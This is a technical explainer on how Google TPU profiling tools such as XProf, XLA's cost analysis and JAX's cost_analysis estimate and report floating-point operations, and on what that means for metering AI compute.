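# How Google TPU Profilers Count Operations: Compiler Estimates, Hardware Counters and Compute Metering

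## How a TPU runs a program and what can be observed

Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are chips that Google designs for machine learning, especially for the matrix multiplications that make up most of the arithmetic in a neural network. Google rents them out through its cloud service. Several software tools can report the number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) in one step of a program, the rate at which the chip performed them in FLOPs per second (FLOP/s), or the share of the chip's capacity that the program used. A FLOP is one addition or one multiplication, so a multiply-add counts as two.

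The number of operations that a tool reports can come from the chip or from the compiler. Registers on the chip can count events as they happen. The compiler, XLA, translates the user's code into machine instructions, and can also calculate a number beforehand from the sizes of the arrays. The figure that most users see first comes from XLA. It appears in XProf, Google's profiler for TPU programs, which draws a timeline of everything that ran. Clicking on an operation shows its duration, which is measured, and often its FLOPs, which are "statically acquired from XLA during compilation", according to *Trace Viewer Tool* from OpenXLA, the open-source project around the compiler. XLA has no basis for an estimate when a programmer writes the code for an operation by hand. OpenXLA's *Custom call profiling* warns that two of XProf's tools report 0.0 GFLOP/s for such code even while the chip is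 executing it.

This matters to anyone who wants to meter AI computation, which means recording how much work a chip has done in a way that people other than its user can rely on. A compiler's estimate describes a program, so it is evidence of work only if someone can also show that the chip ran that program and how many times. The estimate also comes from software on the user's side. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* explains that customers have root access to the virtual machine that drives the chips and can run arbitrary code on it. A hardware count can't be converted to FLOPs until someone establishes which event the register counts and how many FLOPs each event represents.

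### The chip

A TPU's main processing core is the TensorCore, and the chips in current use have one or two. Each TensorCore has one or more matrix units (MXUs), which do nearly all the arithmetic. It also has a vector unit for element-by-element work such as activation functions, and a scalar unit for control flow and memory addresses. Several generations also have SparseCores, separate processors for the irregular memory lookups that recommendation models need. The v6e chip has two, and Ironwood, the seventh generation, has four. Because SparseCores are outside the TensorCore, measurements of TensorCore activity don't include their work.

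Weights and input data start in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a large store next to the cores. VMEM, a much smaller on-chip memory, is closer to the arithmetic units. *How to Think About TPUs*, from How To Scale Your Model, estimates that VMEM's bandwidth to the matrix unit (MXU) is around 22 times that of HBM. To multiply two matrices, the chip copies blocks of both from HBM into VMEM, feeds them to the MXU and copies the results back, overlapping the copying and multiplying as far as possible. If the copies take longer than the arithmetic, the MXU waits, so a TPU can run a program continuously while its MXU does little.

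The MXU is a systolic array, a square grid of cells that each perform one multiply-add and pass the result directly to a neighboring cell instead of sending it back to memory. *Decoding the JAX AI Stack*, a 2026 lecture by Google engineer Mandalapu, illustrates this with a three-by-three grid. The chip first loads one weight into each cell, where it stays. Input values then enter from the top on a staggered schedule. The first input, X11, is multiplied by the weight W11 in the top left cell. On the next cycle, the product moves one cell to the right, where X12 has just arrived, and that cell adds W12·X12. The third cell in the row adds W13·X13, and the finished sum leaves the grid as the first output. Meanwhile, X11 has moved down a row, where the computation of the next output has begun.

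Filling and emptying the grid takes time. Mandalapu gives 3N − 1 cycles for a single N-by-N product, which is 8 cycles for the small 3 × 3 example. Nine cells could perform 72 multiply-adds in that time, but the product needs only 27. In a long calculation, the next inputs follow without a gap, so the loss almost disappears. How To Scale Your Model says that a 128 × 128 array running steadily multiplies an 8 × 128 matrix by a 128 × 128 matrix every 8 cycles. That is 131,072 multiply-adds, or 16,384 per cycle, one for each cell.

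The peak rates in the table come from Google Cloud's *TPU v4*, *TPU v5e*, *TPU v6e* and *TPU7x (Ironwood)*. They are for bfloat16 (bf16), the 16-bit number format in which the MXU takes its inputs. The MXU adds up the products in 32-bit format.

| Chip | TensorCores | Matrix units per chip | Peak rate, bf16 (trillion FLOP/s) | HBM | HBM bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v4 | 2 | 8 of 128 × 128 | 275 | 32 GiB | 1,200 |
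| v5e | 1 | 4 of 128 × 128 | 197 | 16 GB | 800 |
| v6e (Trillium) | 1 | 2 of 256 × 256 | 918 | 32 GB | 1,638 |
| v7 (Ironwood) | 2 | 256 × 256 each | 2,307 | 192 GiB | 7,380 |

A peak rate should equal the number of cells, times two, times the clock rate. This gives a clock of about 1.05 GHz for v4 and about 1.5 GHz for v5e, both unremarkable. The v6e figures require either a 3.5 GHz clock or cells that complete more than one multiply-add per cycle, and Google Cloud gives no clock rate for the chip. Its general description of the architecture also lists 16K multiply-adds per cycle for every MXU, which fits the 128 × 128 array but not the 256 × 256 one. Converting a count of busy cycles into a count of FLOPs would require firmer numbers than these.

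The peak also depends on the number format. Ironwood's peak doubles to 4,614 trillion FLOP/s with 8-bit inputs. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) gives peaks for the two next-generation chips of 12,600 trillion FLOP/s for TPU 8t and 10,100 trillion FLOP/s for TPU 8i. These are for a 4-bit format, so they are not comparable with the figures in the bf16 column. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* lists both chips as coming soon and Ironwood as generally available.

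These constants are the denominator of many utilization percentages. *JAXBench* (2026), a benchmark for automatically optimized TPU code, defines MXU utilization on a v6e as FLOPs divided by the median running time and then by 918 trillion, a calculation that uses no reading from the MXU.

### One multiplication, from Python to the chip

Much TPU software is written in JAX, a Python library from Google. For *From JAX to VLIW*, Toulme rented a v6e for under a dollar, ran a small JAX function on it and saved the compiler's output at every stage. The function resembles a miniature attention layer, and its first step multiplies a 16 × 64 matrix by a 64 × 64 matrix.

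In the source code this step is the expression `x @ w1`. When the Python function is first called, JAX runs it with placeholders that have a shape and a data type but no data, and records each operation applied to them. JAX converts this record into StableHLO, a hardware-independent form, and then into HLO, the representation XLA works on. An HLO program is a graph of array operations, in which the multiplication is a single node named "dot" with two inputs and a 16 × 64 output. Because HLO fixes every array dimension at compile time, FLOPs can be calculated without running the program.

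XLA then rewrites the graph, which took 71 passes in Toulme's case. It turned the dot operation into a convolution, probably because both run on the same matrix hardware, and merged it with the squaring and summing that followed. XLA combined about 25 operations into five fused kernels, blocks of code that run as one unit and keep their intermediate results on the chip. It also wrote an estimated running time beside each kernel, which was 2,248 clock cycles for the one containing the first multiplication.

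Google's closed-source TPU backend then translates each kernel into low-level operations (LLO) that correspond to the chip's physical units. After 78 more passes, it packs them into LLO bundles, each of which is the group of machine instructions that the core issues to its units in one clock cycle. The first kernel came to 71 bundles. They include instructions that push weights into the array, one that streams the inputs through, and one that pops the finished sums out. In the bundle after the pop, the vector unit squares the result while another instruction stores it.

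At run time, the host computer launches the compiled binary, and the Python program continues without waiting for the result. A top-level program of 174 bundles copies the weights from HBM to VMEM and calls the five kernels in turn. After each kernel, it issues a trace instruction with an identifying number, which a profiler can use to work out how long the kernel took. These instructions only mark points in the program, so a profiler can't get operation counts from them.

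### The cost of a matrix product

Suppose a matrix with m rows and k columns is multiplied by one with k rows and n columns. The result has m·n entries. Each entry is the sum of k products, which takes k multiplications and, if the running sum starts from zero, k additions. The total is

FLOPs = 2 · m · k · n.

A stricter count would leave out the initial addition to zero and give m·n·(2k − 1). The simpler formula is the usual one, and it matches a systolic array, whose cells multiply and add in a single step. For Toulme's first multiplication, the simpler formula gives 2 · 16 · 64 · 64 = 131,072 FLOPs.

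At its peak rate, a v6e would finish that in about 0.14 nanoseconds. XLA estimates that the kernel takes 2,248 cycles, which is more than half a microsecond even at 3.5 GHz. Most of the gap is the fixed time needed to move data and fill pipelines, even for a tiny problem, but the matrix's shape also contributes because 64 × 64 weights occupy only one sixteenth of a 256 × 256 array. In a conference presentation on an earlier TPU generation, Google designers Norrie and Patil (2020) compared array sizes at equal peak FLOP/s and put the utilization of four 128 × 128 arrays at 1.6 times that of one 256 × 256 array. The formula returns 131,072 regardless of these overheads or how much of the array is in use.

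Mandalapu's lecture gives a larger example, an attention calculation on 1,024 × 512 matrices. After XLA compiles the function, but before it runs, JAX's `cost_analysis()` call returns 2.15 billion FLOPs. Nearly all of them come from two matrix products of 2 · 1,024 · 512 · 1,024 FLOPs each, which total 2.147 billion. The slide describes this prediction as operations "performed by the MXU", which makes it easy to mistake for a measurement.

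The same output lists 2.10 million transcendental operations, here exponentials. The attention matrix has 1,024 × 1,024 entries, about 1.05 million, and each mathematically requires one exponential. The compiled program calculates each exponential twice because, Mandalapu explains, recomputing them takes less time than writing 4 MB to memory and reading it back. The doubled count fits that explanation. The compiler therefore counts operations in the program as XLA has rewritten it, which may do more arithmetic than the user's formula requires. XLA also applies separate counting rules to operations other than matrix products.

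### What XProf collects

Google built XProf for its own engineers and later released it as open source within OpenXLA, according to *XProf* by Kumar, Baiocchi Paredes and colleagues (2026). Outside users first knew it as a plugin for TensorBoard, the dashboard that accompanies Google's TensorFlow library. *tf-Darshan* (2020) describes the profiling interface that TensorFlow had just added in version 2.2.0. The interface collected traces from processors and graphics chips, and users could start it from the code or from another machine over the network. The tools can now run without TensorBoard, according to OpenXLA's *XProf*. In March 2026, Google announced public versions of several low-level views, including one of LLO bundles, in *Advanced TPU optimization with XProf* (2026). The main description of the system is *XProf* by Hundt, Kumar and colleagues (2026), a paper for the MLSys conference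 of May 2026.

The slides for Google Cloud's conference talk *XProf* (2026) list four kinds of data the profiler collects: compiler metadata, hardware traces, performance counters and host annotations.

XLA produces the compiler metadata, which include the estimated FLOPs and bytes. XProf uses the metadata to map an address in the machine code to an HLO operation and then to a line of Python. Without them, a TPU profile would show time spans but not which operations ran in them.

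Hardware traces supply the time spans. The chip writes time-stamped records as the program passes its markers, and a shared clock, the Global Timestamp Counter, synchronizes thousands of chips. Timing on the device avoids the host overhead that is included when timing from Python. *JAXBench* found that this overhead can make up 10–20% of the measured time for kernels shorter than a millisecond. OpenXLA describes only the row of XLA operations in XProf's TPU timeline as directly grounded in the collected profile. XProf derives the other rows with the help of compiler information, user annotations and heuristics.

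Performance counters are registers on the chip that increase when some event occurs, such as the issue of a matrix instruction. XProf can display more than 16,000 of them, and from Ironwood onward it can also sample a selected few during a run, at intervals as short as one microsecond. Google's *Unlocking TPU performance* (2026) ranks the profiler's metrics by reliability. It rates those from hardware registers highest, as "100% Trustworthy", and advises caution with metrics based on XLA's cost models, especially for hand-written kernels. The ranking is meant for engineers tuning their own code, who have no reason to falsify the readings. An outsider would still need to check that a reported value came from the register and determine how many FLOPs it represents.

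The host annotations, called TraceMe, record what the host CPU was doing. Developers mark regions of interest in their code, and XProf later links these to events on the TPU. The annotations help explain why a TPU was idle, but they contain no information about arithmetic.

Profiling adds little overhead to the running program. Hundt and colleagues report an overhead below 1% when profiling thousands of chips, and their conference poster, also titled *XProf*, reports less than 0.28% of host processor time on TPUs and about 2.3% on graphics chips. Coverage limits profiling more than overhead does. A user normally captures a few training steps, either through calls in the code or on demand from a profiling server that the code has to start, as Google Cloud's *Profile your model on Cloud TPU VMs* explains. An always-on mode announced in March 2026 keeps roughly the last 90 seconds in a buffer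 on the host and overwrites older data. A profile is therefore a detailed sample that the user chooses to take from a run that may last weeks.

Google Cloud also monitors TPUs separately, without a profile. Its agents sample running chips and publish a few metrics for each. These include the duty cycle, which is the share of time the chip was running any program, and TensorCore utilization, which is the operations a TensorCore performed as a percentage of the maximum it supports. The metrics can cover a whole job, but they do not break its work down by operation.

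## How the XLA compiler estimates operations before a program runs

XProf's FLOP figures come from `HloCostAnalysis`, a part of XLA that computes the FLOP count and memory usage of every operation in the HLO graph. *HLO Passes*, OpenXLA's guide to XLA's processing steps, lists it as an analysis, meaning it reads the graph without changing it.

XLA uses this analysis to help choose between ways of running the same program. *Use cost analysis to order buffers to be assigned in mem space* (Ilbeyi, 2019) used it to decide which arrays get space in a chip's fast memory. The estimates help XLA find operations that spend most of their time waiting for data, which gain the most from that space.

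The version of XLA for graphics chips (GPUs) uses the analysis to decide which operations to fuse into one kernel. According to thomasjoerg, in *Cost Models in XLA GPU*, the compiler predicts the running time of each candidate kernel as

device time = max(compute time, memory time) + launch overhead.

XLA estimates compute time from the number of operations, the clock cycles each type of operation takes and the number of threads that can share the work. It estimates memory time from the number of bytes the kernel reads and writes. XLA then performs the fusions that it predicts will save the most time.

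For this purpose, the predictions only need to rank the options roughly correctly. When thomasjoerg plotted predicted against measured times for kernels from a range of models, most points followed a line, with outliers mostly within a factor of ten. The developers found this accurate enough to steer fusion. These errors are in predicted time, which can be wrong even when the FLOP count used to calculate it is exact.

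### The counting rules

`HloCostAnalysis` goes through the graph one operation at a time. A function for each type of operation returns three main quantities: FLOPs, transcendental operations such as exponentials, and bytes read or written. XLA adds these to running totals for the program. The table gives the FLOP rules in XLA's public source code as of 2025.

| Operation | FLOPs |
|---|---|
| Matrix product | 2 × entries in the result × length of the dimension summed over |
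| Convolution | 2 × multiply-adds on real input values, leaving out padding |
| Addition, multiplication, comparison and other elementwise operations | 1 per entry in the result |
| Exponential, logarithm, tanh, square root | None, but 1 transcendental operation per entry in the result |
| Reduction, such as a sum over rows | (entries in the input − entries in the result) × FLOPs in the combining function |
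| Transpose, copy, gather | None |
| Fusion | Sum of the FLOPs of the operations inside it |

Consider a layer that multiplies a [1024, 4096] array of activations by a [4096, 4096] array of weights. The rule gives

2 · 1,024 · 4,096 · 4,096 = 34,359,738,368 FLOPs,

or 0.034 TFLOP (trillion FLOPs). The default rule for bytes adds up the sizes of the inputs and the output. In bf16, which takes two bytes per number, that comes to 50.3 MB. At the v6e's peak rates, the arithmetic would take 37 microseconds and the memory traffic 31 microseconds. A compiler that used the formula above would therefore expect arithmetic to be the limit for this layer.

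The convolution rule matters even for programs that contain no convolutions, because XLA can rewrite a matrix product as a convolution, as it did in Toulme's example. Both rules give the same count in that case. The convolution rule's count can differ from a count of hardware activity when the input is padded with extra zeros around its edge. For example, a filter three entries wide that slides along a row of five numbers, with one zero added at each end, produces five outputs from 15 multiplications. Two of those multiplications involve an added zero, so XLA counts 13 multiply-adds, or 26 FLOPs, although the matrix unit may still process the zeros.

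For reductions, XLA follows the stricter convention of not counting the initial addition to zero, so it counts 4,095 FLOPs for summing 4,096 numbers. It would count m·n·(2k − 1) FLOPs for a matrix product written as an elementwise multiplication followed by a sum, provided it left the two steps in that form, compared with 2·m·n·k for the built-in operation. With k = 4,096, the difference is about 0.01%.

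For a fusion, XLA adds up the FLOPs of every operation inside but counts only the bytes that enter or leave the kernel. According to thomasjoerg, XLA counts a fraction of an input's bytes if the kernel reads only a slice of it, and counts an input more than once if the kernel reads it several times.

The "flops" figure in the output also includes integer operations. In JAX's *Ahead-of-time lowering and compilation*, a guide to compiling a function before running it, the example function computes 2·x + y, where x and y are single 32-bit integers. The analysis returns 2.0, correctly counting one multiplication and one addition, although neither is a floating-point operation. The count also doesn't depend on the number format. An 8-bit product and a 16-bit product of the same shape get the same count, even though Ironwood's peak rate is twice as high for 8-bit inputs.

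Other counters use different conventions. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a custom counter for JAX programs to compare how much computation several kinds of model need. Like XLA, it counts two FLOPs per multiply-add in a matrix product, but it counts one FLOP per input entry in a reduction and leaves out comparisons, selections and sorting. These choices hardly affect the total for a program dominated by large matrix products, but they can matter for one that mostly sorts, compares and adds.

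Hardware-specific versions of XLA can also replace the shared rules. The GPU version has its own subclass, `GpuHloCostAnalysis`. Google's TPU backend is closed source, so outsiders can't inspect any changes it makes and have to test it with programs whose operation counts they know. In one such test, Mandalapu's attention example, the result agreed closely with the formula for matrix products.

### Loops

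Large language models repeat the same kind of layer many times, and JAX programmers can write this repetition in two ways. If they use an ordinary Python loop inside a compiled function, JAX unrolls it during tracing, so the HLO graph contains a separate copy of every layer. If they use `jax.lax.scan`, JAX keeps the loop as a single HLO operation called While, which shortens compilation because XLA processes the layer only once.

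A While operation contains two graphs, one for the body of the loop and one for the condition that decides whether to continue. In the 2025 source code, XLA's analysis counted each graph once, however many times the loop would run. According to a comment in the code, this is because the compiler can't always determine the number of iterations.

The forward pass of a model with 32 of the layers described above takes 32 · 0.0344 = 1.10 TFLOP. With `scan`, the program-level analysis reports 0.034 TFLOP plus a few operations for the loop counter, about 3% of the true figure. The result also depends on `scan`'s `unroll` setting, which places several iterations in each pass through the loop body.

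| How the programmer writes the 32 layers | Reported cost (TFLOP) | Actual cost (TFLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Python loop | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| `scan`, with the default `unroll=1` | 0.034 | 1.10 |
| `scan`, with `unroll=4` | 0.137 | 1.10 |
| `scan`, with `unroll=32` | 1.10 | 1.10 |

All four programs do the same matrix arithmetic. A safe correction multiplies only the loop body's count by 32, because most models also do work outside the loop. If this model ended by multiplying its [1024, 4096] output by a [4096, 32000] array to score every word in its vocabulary, that step would take 0.268 TFLOP and run once. The analysis would report 0.303 TFLOP for the whole program, compared with an actual total of 1.37, and multiplying the reported total by 32 would give 9.7.

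The loop in this example has a fixed length. A separate XLA pass looks for such lengths and attaches those it finds to the While operations. Someone with the compiled program could therefore multiply the operation count of each loop body by its number of iterations, working outward from the innermost loop. If a loop instead runs until an error falls below some threshold, the number of iterations depends on the data, so the program gives only the operation count for one iteration and the number of iterations has to come from the run.

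The counter in *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* avoids the problem by reading the jaxpr, the record of operations that JAX makes at an earlier stage, when it traces a function. A `scan` still has an explicit length there, so the counter can multiply the operation count of the loop body by that length. The counter also wraps every compiled function and counts how often the program calls it, so the total includes the repeated calls from training loops that remain in ordinary Python.

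A later release of XLA could adopt the same multiplication, and users might not notice. They can check a given version by compiling the same `scan` with 32 and then 64 layers. If the two FLOP figures are almost identical, that version counts the loop body once.

### Branches and variable sizes

A conditional operation runs one of several branches, depending on a value the program computes. XLA analyzes every branch and takes the highest figure for each quantity separately. If one branch needs 10 GFLOP and 1 GB of memory traffic, and the other needs 1 GFLOP and 5 GB, XLA reports 10 GFLOP and 5 GB, although neither branch needs both.

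For a conditional, the analysis counts the branch with the most operations, so the estimate is an upper limit. A model that skips a layer for half of its inputs gets the same estimate as one that never skips it. This overestimate doesn't necessarily cancel the underestimate from loops. When a conditional is inside a loop, the analysis counts that branch only once, even if the loop reaches the conditional thousands of times.

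Variable array sizes cause less trouble because JAX compiles a function for particular shapes. When the function is called with a new shape, JAX traces and compiles it again, and each version gets its own estimate. Estimating the total operations of a service that handles requests of many lengths would also require knowing how often each version ran.

To avoid compiling too many versions, programmers often pad their data to a few standard sizes. If a request has 700 tokens (pieces of text) and the program pads it to 1,024, the estimate for the example layer is still 0.034 TFLOP. About 32% of those operations are on rows that contain no data. The estimate correctly includes them because the chip multiplies those rows too. HLO can also mark a dimension as variable up to a fixed maximum, and the counting rules then use the maximum.

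### Hand-written kernels

A custom call appears in the graph as a name with inputs and outputs of known shape, so XLA can determine how much data goes in and out but not what happens in between. In the 2025 source code, the general rule sets FLOPs and bytes to −1, meaning unknown. According to a comment in the code, this is better than stopping with an error, which would leave the user with no figures for the rest of the program.

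On TPUs, this gap causes XProf's readings of 0.0 GFLOP/s. OpenXLA explains that XLA has no cost model for `tpu_custom_call`, the operation that contains a kernel written in Pallas, JAX's kernel language. The same tools show 0.0% matrix-unit utilization and list the kernel's bottleneck as "Unknown". A zero is more misleading than −1 because it could be a genuine result. Either value can also go unnoticed in a program's total because the other operations still contribute billions of FLOPs.

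The missing amounts can be large. OpenXLA tests its tools on FlashAttention, a widely used kernel that computes attention in blocks to save memory, with arrays of size 8 × 4,096 × 128. If these dimensions are attention heads, tokens and numbers per head, each of the two matrix products requires 2 · 8 · 4,096 · 4,096 · 128 FLOPs, the same number as one layer in the loop example. One call to the kernel therefore requires 0.069 TFLOP, or about half that if each token attends only to earlier tokens and the kernel skips the rest.

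Programmers can supply the missing figure themselves through `cost_estimate`, an optional argument to `pallas_call`, the JAX function that creates a kernel. The argument takes a `CostEstimate` object containing the programmer's numbers for FLOPs, transcendental operations and bytes. By default, there is no estimate.

The object is meant to help XLA schedule the kernel. Where it can, XLA overlaps slow operations, such as sending data between chips, with computation that doesn't depend on them. Doing this well requires a rough estimate of how long each computation will take. OpenXLA's *LHS Cost Model* describes this process for GPUs, where a component called the Latency Hiding Scheduler orders operations to minimize total running time. Its estimates come from tables of measured performance for matrix products and from formulas for many other operations. Neither method works for a kernel that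 XLA can't analyze, so XLA uses the kernel author's numbers instead.

In October 2024, JAX added `pl.estimate_cost()`, which produces these numbers automatically. According to JAX's *Pallas Changelog*, it constructs the estimate from a reference function, which is a plain JAX version of the same calculation. The estimate is accurate only if the reference does about as much work as the kernel. For example, a simple reference for attention might compute all 4,096 × 4,096 scores and then discard the nearly half that are for later tokens, while the kernel skips most of those. The reference would then give nearly twice the kernel's actual FLOPs.

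XLA cannot check the author's figure against the kernel. An author could enter zero, or a thousand times the real number, and the kernel would still return the same result. A wrong figure might slow the program through poor scheduling, but the slowdown wouldn't reveal the correct number. Supplying an estimate may not correct the display in XProf either, since OpenXLA applies its warning about zeros to Pallas kernels in general.

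A reviewer who has the kernel's source code can still work out its FLOPs. Pallas has a debugging mode that turns the kernel into ordinary JAX operations and runs them in a `scan` over its blocks. XLA can analyze those operations, but the loop problem also applies to the `scan`. Suppose a kernel computes the example layer in 256 blocks of 128 × 128 outputs. Each block takes 2 · 128 · 4,096 · 128 = 134,217,728 FLOPs. An analysis that counts the loop body once gives the FLOPs for one block, and the reviewer has to multiply by 256 to get the full 0.034 TFLOP.

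The reviewer can also read the code that the compiler generates. Google explains that, with the right compiler flags, XProf's graph viewer displays the intermediate code inside a custom call. The reviewer can then count the operations by hand or write a program to count them, but the standard analysis doesn't use the intermediate code.

### Reading the estimate in JAX

JAX users can request an estimate at two stages. Calling `lower()` on a traced function produces the program that JAX passes to XLA, and calling `compile()` on the result produces the optimized program for a particular type of chip. Both objects have a `cost_analysis()` method. According to the JAX source code (JAX, 2022), the estimate for a lowered function leaves out compiler optimizations, "which may drastically affect the cost". The estimate for a compiled function includes them.

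Some optimizations reduce the count. If a function computes sin(x) + sin(x), the lowered program contains two sines and an addition. Because the sines are identical, XLA computes only one, and the number of transcendental operations falls from two to one. XLA also removes operations with unused results and evaluates constant expressions during compilation.

Some simplifications happen so early that neither estimate includes the original operations. For example, if a JAX user fixes x at 7 before compiling the function 2·x + y from above, the lowered program only adds 14 to y. An estimate based on that program would give one operation instead of two, although the Python function is unchanged.

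Rematerialization increases the operation count. The backward pass of training reuses results from the forward pass, and storing them all takes a lot of memory, so XLA can discard some and recompute them later. OpenXLA describes the technique as necessary for running many large models. In the example layer, a training step normally needs one matrix product in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. Recomputing the forward product adds a fourth, which raises the FLOPs by a third even though the model and its data stay the same. If the compiler itself decides to recompute, the extra work appears only in the compiled estimate.

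The increase reflects work that the chip actually does, but a user comparing two models may want to exclude it. XProf can partly separate this work. OpenXLA's *HLO Op Stats Tool* describes a chart of the time a program spends on rematerialization, which XProf identifies from compiler metadata.

Splitting a program across several chips also changes the estimate. XLA performs the split on the HLO graph during compilation. Suppose four chips share the example layer by dividing the columns of the weight array equally. The lowered program still contains the full multiplication, which requires 0.034 TFLOP. The compiled program that each chip runs multiplies a [1024, 4096] array by a [4096, 1024] array, which requires 0.0086 TFLOP. A user has to multiply that number by four to get the total for the layer. Anyone who compares the lowered and compiled figures without accounting for the split could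 mistake the difference for a large gain from optimization.

JAX describes `cost_analysis()` as a debugging aid. According to JAX's reference for the method, the output may be inconsistent between versions or even between successive calls, and the method returns nothing if the compiler doesn't support it. The compilation guide adds that the output is not guaranteed to stay the same from one day to the next.

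The format has changed. For compiled functions, the 2022 code returned a list of dictionaries, one for each HLO module in the program. In a later change, *Compute cost-analysis on only one HLO module*, JAX's developers dropped the unfinished plan to support several modules and prepared to return a single dictionary. A script written for the old format would then need changes, even if the FLOP figure stayed the same.

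In the 2022 code, JAX got the number by first requesting an analysis from the compiled program. It used XLA's general analysis only if that request failed because the feature was missing. On a TPU, the first request can call Google's closed-source software. Two machines with the same version of JAX could therefore return different figures for the same function if they had different backends or different versions of libtpu, the library that contains the TPU compiler.

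### The case for static counts

A static count is exact for dense matrix products if each multiply-add counts as two FLOPs. As thomasjoerg notes, the number of multiply-adds is fixed, while memory traffic depends on how the compiler divides the matrices into tiles. The example layer requires 34,359,738,368 FLOPs on any chip at any clock speed, even though its running time varies between runs and may include time spent waiting for data.

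The calculation is also easy to check. Anyone who has the program can read the shapes from the HLO graph and apply the formula, without using the chip or trusting the person who ran the program. They can use a fixed version of XLA, or avoid the unstable JAX interface by writing their own counter. Independent counters agree when they follow the same convention. In a discussion of *The "Ideal" PyTorch FLOP Counter (with __torch_dispatch__)*, a user pointed out that the tool was counting each multiply-add as one operation. Doubling its results made them agree with XLA's.

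The compiler's estimate is also available before anyone spends money on running the program. ds-hwang (2025), in *Trainer*, proposed adding such an analysis to a training library for JAX, so that researchers could estimate how much memory and computation a job would need, and whether arithmetic or memory would limit its speed, before launching it. A hardware counter can't help at that stage because the program hasn't yet executed any operations.

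The argument is strongest for programs that consist mostly of dense matrix products in plain HLO. Much of a neural network's computation is of this kind, and mistakes in the elementwise rules barely affect the total count. It is weaker for programs that rely on Pallas kernels, because the largest matrix products may be inside operations that XLA doesn't analyze. Fixed-length loops are a smaller problem because anyone with the program can correct for them.

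Even a perfect operation count covers only one run of the program, and a training job might run the same compiled step a million times. Counting the runs in software, as in *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data*, works well for people measuring their own experiments. An outsider would have to trust the user's software for the number of runs or find evidence of it on the chip.

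## Profiler figures that divide estimated operations by measured time

A profile records which operations a chip executed and how long each one took, so it can show that a program ran, which a compiler's estimate alone can't. For the amount of arithmetic in each operation, XProf still relies on XLA. The FLOP rates it reports are therefore hybrids:

rate = FLOPs estimated by XLA / time measured on the chip.

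XProf's HLO Op Stats table has one row for every HLO operation. OpenXLA writes in its guide to the table that the rates combine "the compiler's static cost analysis (numerator), and profiled execution time (denominator)". XProf also powers the Profile tab in TensorBoard, according to OpenXLA's *Profiling JAX computations with XProf*, so the figures there come from the same source.

### A multiplication on v5e

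The blog post *TPU Profiling* gives an example from a single v5e chip. The program multiplies an array of size 32 × 1,024 × 8,192 by a matrix of size 8,192 × 32,768. The first array acts as a matrix with 32 · 1,024 = 32,768 rows, so the multiplication requires

2 · 32,768 · 8,192 · 32,768 = 17.59 trillion FLOPs (17.59 TFLOP).

At the v5e's peak of 197 TFLOP/s, the estimated operations would take 89.3 milliseconds. The profile showed 94.1 milliseconds, which gives a rate of 187 TFLOP/s and a utilization of 95%.

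If XLA counted each multiply-add as one FLOP instead of two, the estimate would be 8.80 TFLOP, but the multiplication would still take 94.1 milliseconds. XProf would report 93.5 TFLOP/s and a utilization of about 47%, although the chip had done the same work. An engineer might look for a bottleneck that didn't exist. If the estimate were zero, as it is for a Pallas kernel, the reported utilization would be zero too.

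An overestimate is easier to notice in this case. A v5e can perform at most 18.5 TFLOP in 94.1 milliseconds, so an estimate more than about 5% too high would put utilization above 100%, which is impossible. This check is much weaker for an operation that spends most of its time waiting. If the true utilization is 10%, the estimate can be almost ten times the correct value before the calculated utilization exceeds 100%.

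High utilization for one operation also doesn't mean that the whole program is efficient. *TPU Profiling* splits a smaller multiplication across eight v5e chips, giving each chip 275 billion FLOPs. The expected time is 1.39 milliseconds and the trace showed 1.43, or about 98% of peak. In a second version, each chip stores only part of the weights and collects the rest from the other chips when needed. The profile showed two communication delays of 6 milliseconds each. The multiplication's own row could still show utilization near 98%, but a program that ran it once and then communicated for 12 milliseconds would average about 10%.

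### How the chip times an operation

The time in these calculations comes from the chip's time-stamped trace records. To match these records to operations, XProf maps program counters back to XLA operations, according to Google Cloud. A program counter holds the address of the instruction that a processor is executing. It is unrelated to the performance counters that record hardware activity, and it does not measure how much arithmetic the chip has done.

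The stored trace keeps measured times separate from estimated operation counts. TensorFlow's *package summary* defines an XEvent as a single event on a timeline and XEventMetadata as a record shared by all events of the same type. *Compute Breakdown*, an unofficial set of instructions for AI assistants that analyze TPU profiles, says the FLOPs and bytes are in the shared record. If an operation runs 32 times, the trace can therefore contain 32 different durations but only one FLOP figure for all of them.

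A profiler can time one operation using only the clock of the chip that ran it, but it needs the shared Global Timestamp Counter to compare chips, for example to see whether one is late and keeping the others waiting. Google Cloud describes this counter as a hierarchy in which a leader node exchanges timestamps with the parents of the lowest-level counters.

HLO Op Stats summarizes the events for each operation. "Occurrences" is the number of times the operation ran during the profile. "Total time" is the combined duration of those runs, including time spent in nested operations. "Self time" excludes the nested operations. If a loop takes 6.4 milliseconds, of which the multiplications inside it take 6.3, the loop's total time is 6.4 milliseconds but its self time is only 0.1. Adding the total times of the loop and the multiplications counts the multiplications twice and gives 12.7 milliseconds,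 whereas adding their self times gives the correct 6.4.

A measured duration includes time when the arithmetic units were waiting, which correctly lowers the reported FLOP rate. HLO Op Stats has a column for the percentage of an operation's time spent stalled on direct memory access, the transfer of data between memories. *Compute Breakdown* warns that events on different units of a chip can overlap, so their durations can add up to more than that of the step that contains them.

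The chip's clock speed also affects the result. If the clock ran 10% slower during the v5e multiplication and everything else stayed the same, the operation would take 104.6 milliseconds and its utilization would fall from 95% to 85%. The calculation uses a constant peak rate, so a reader can't tell from the percentage alone whether the clock was slower or the program was less efficient.

### What the tools report

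The table shows where the main figures come from. The last column applies them to the 17.59 TFLOP multiplication, assuming all the arrays are in bf16 and each moves to or from memory once.

| Figure | Estimated by XLA | Measured on the chip | Constant for the chip | v5e example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model GFLOPS/s | FLOPs | Duration | None | 187,000 |
| Normalized GFLOPS/s | FLOPs | Duration | Ratio of peak rates for different number formats | 187,000 |
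| Memory bandwidth | Bytes read and written | Duration | None | 34 GB/s |
| Operational intensity | FLOPs and bytes | Nothing | None | 5,461 FLOPs per byte |
| FLOPS utilization | FLOPs | Duration | Peak rate | 95% |

The memory figures also use XLA's estimates of bytes moved, not measured traffic. The multiplication has two inputs of 0.54 GB each and an output of 2.15 GB, or 3.22 GB in total. Dividing by 94.1 milliseconds gives 34 GB/s, about 4% of the v5e's memory bandwidth. If the chip reads the same blocks of a matrix several times and the estimate counts them only once, the actual traffic will be higher than the tool reports.

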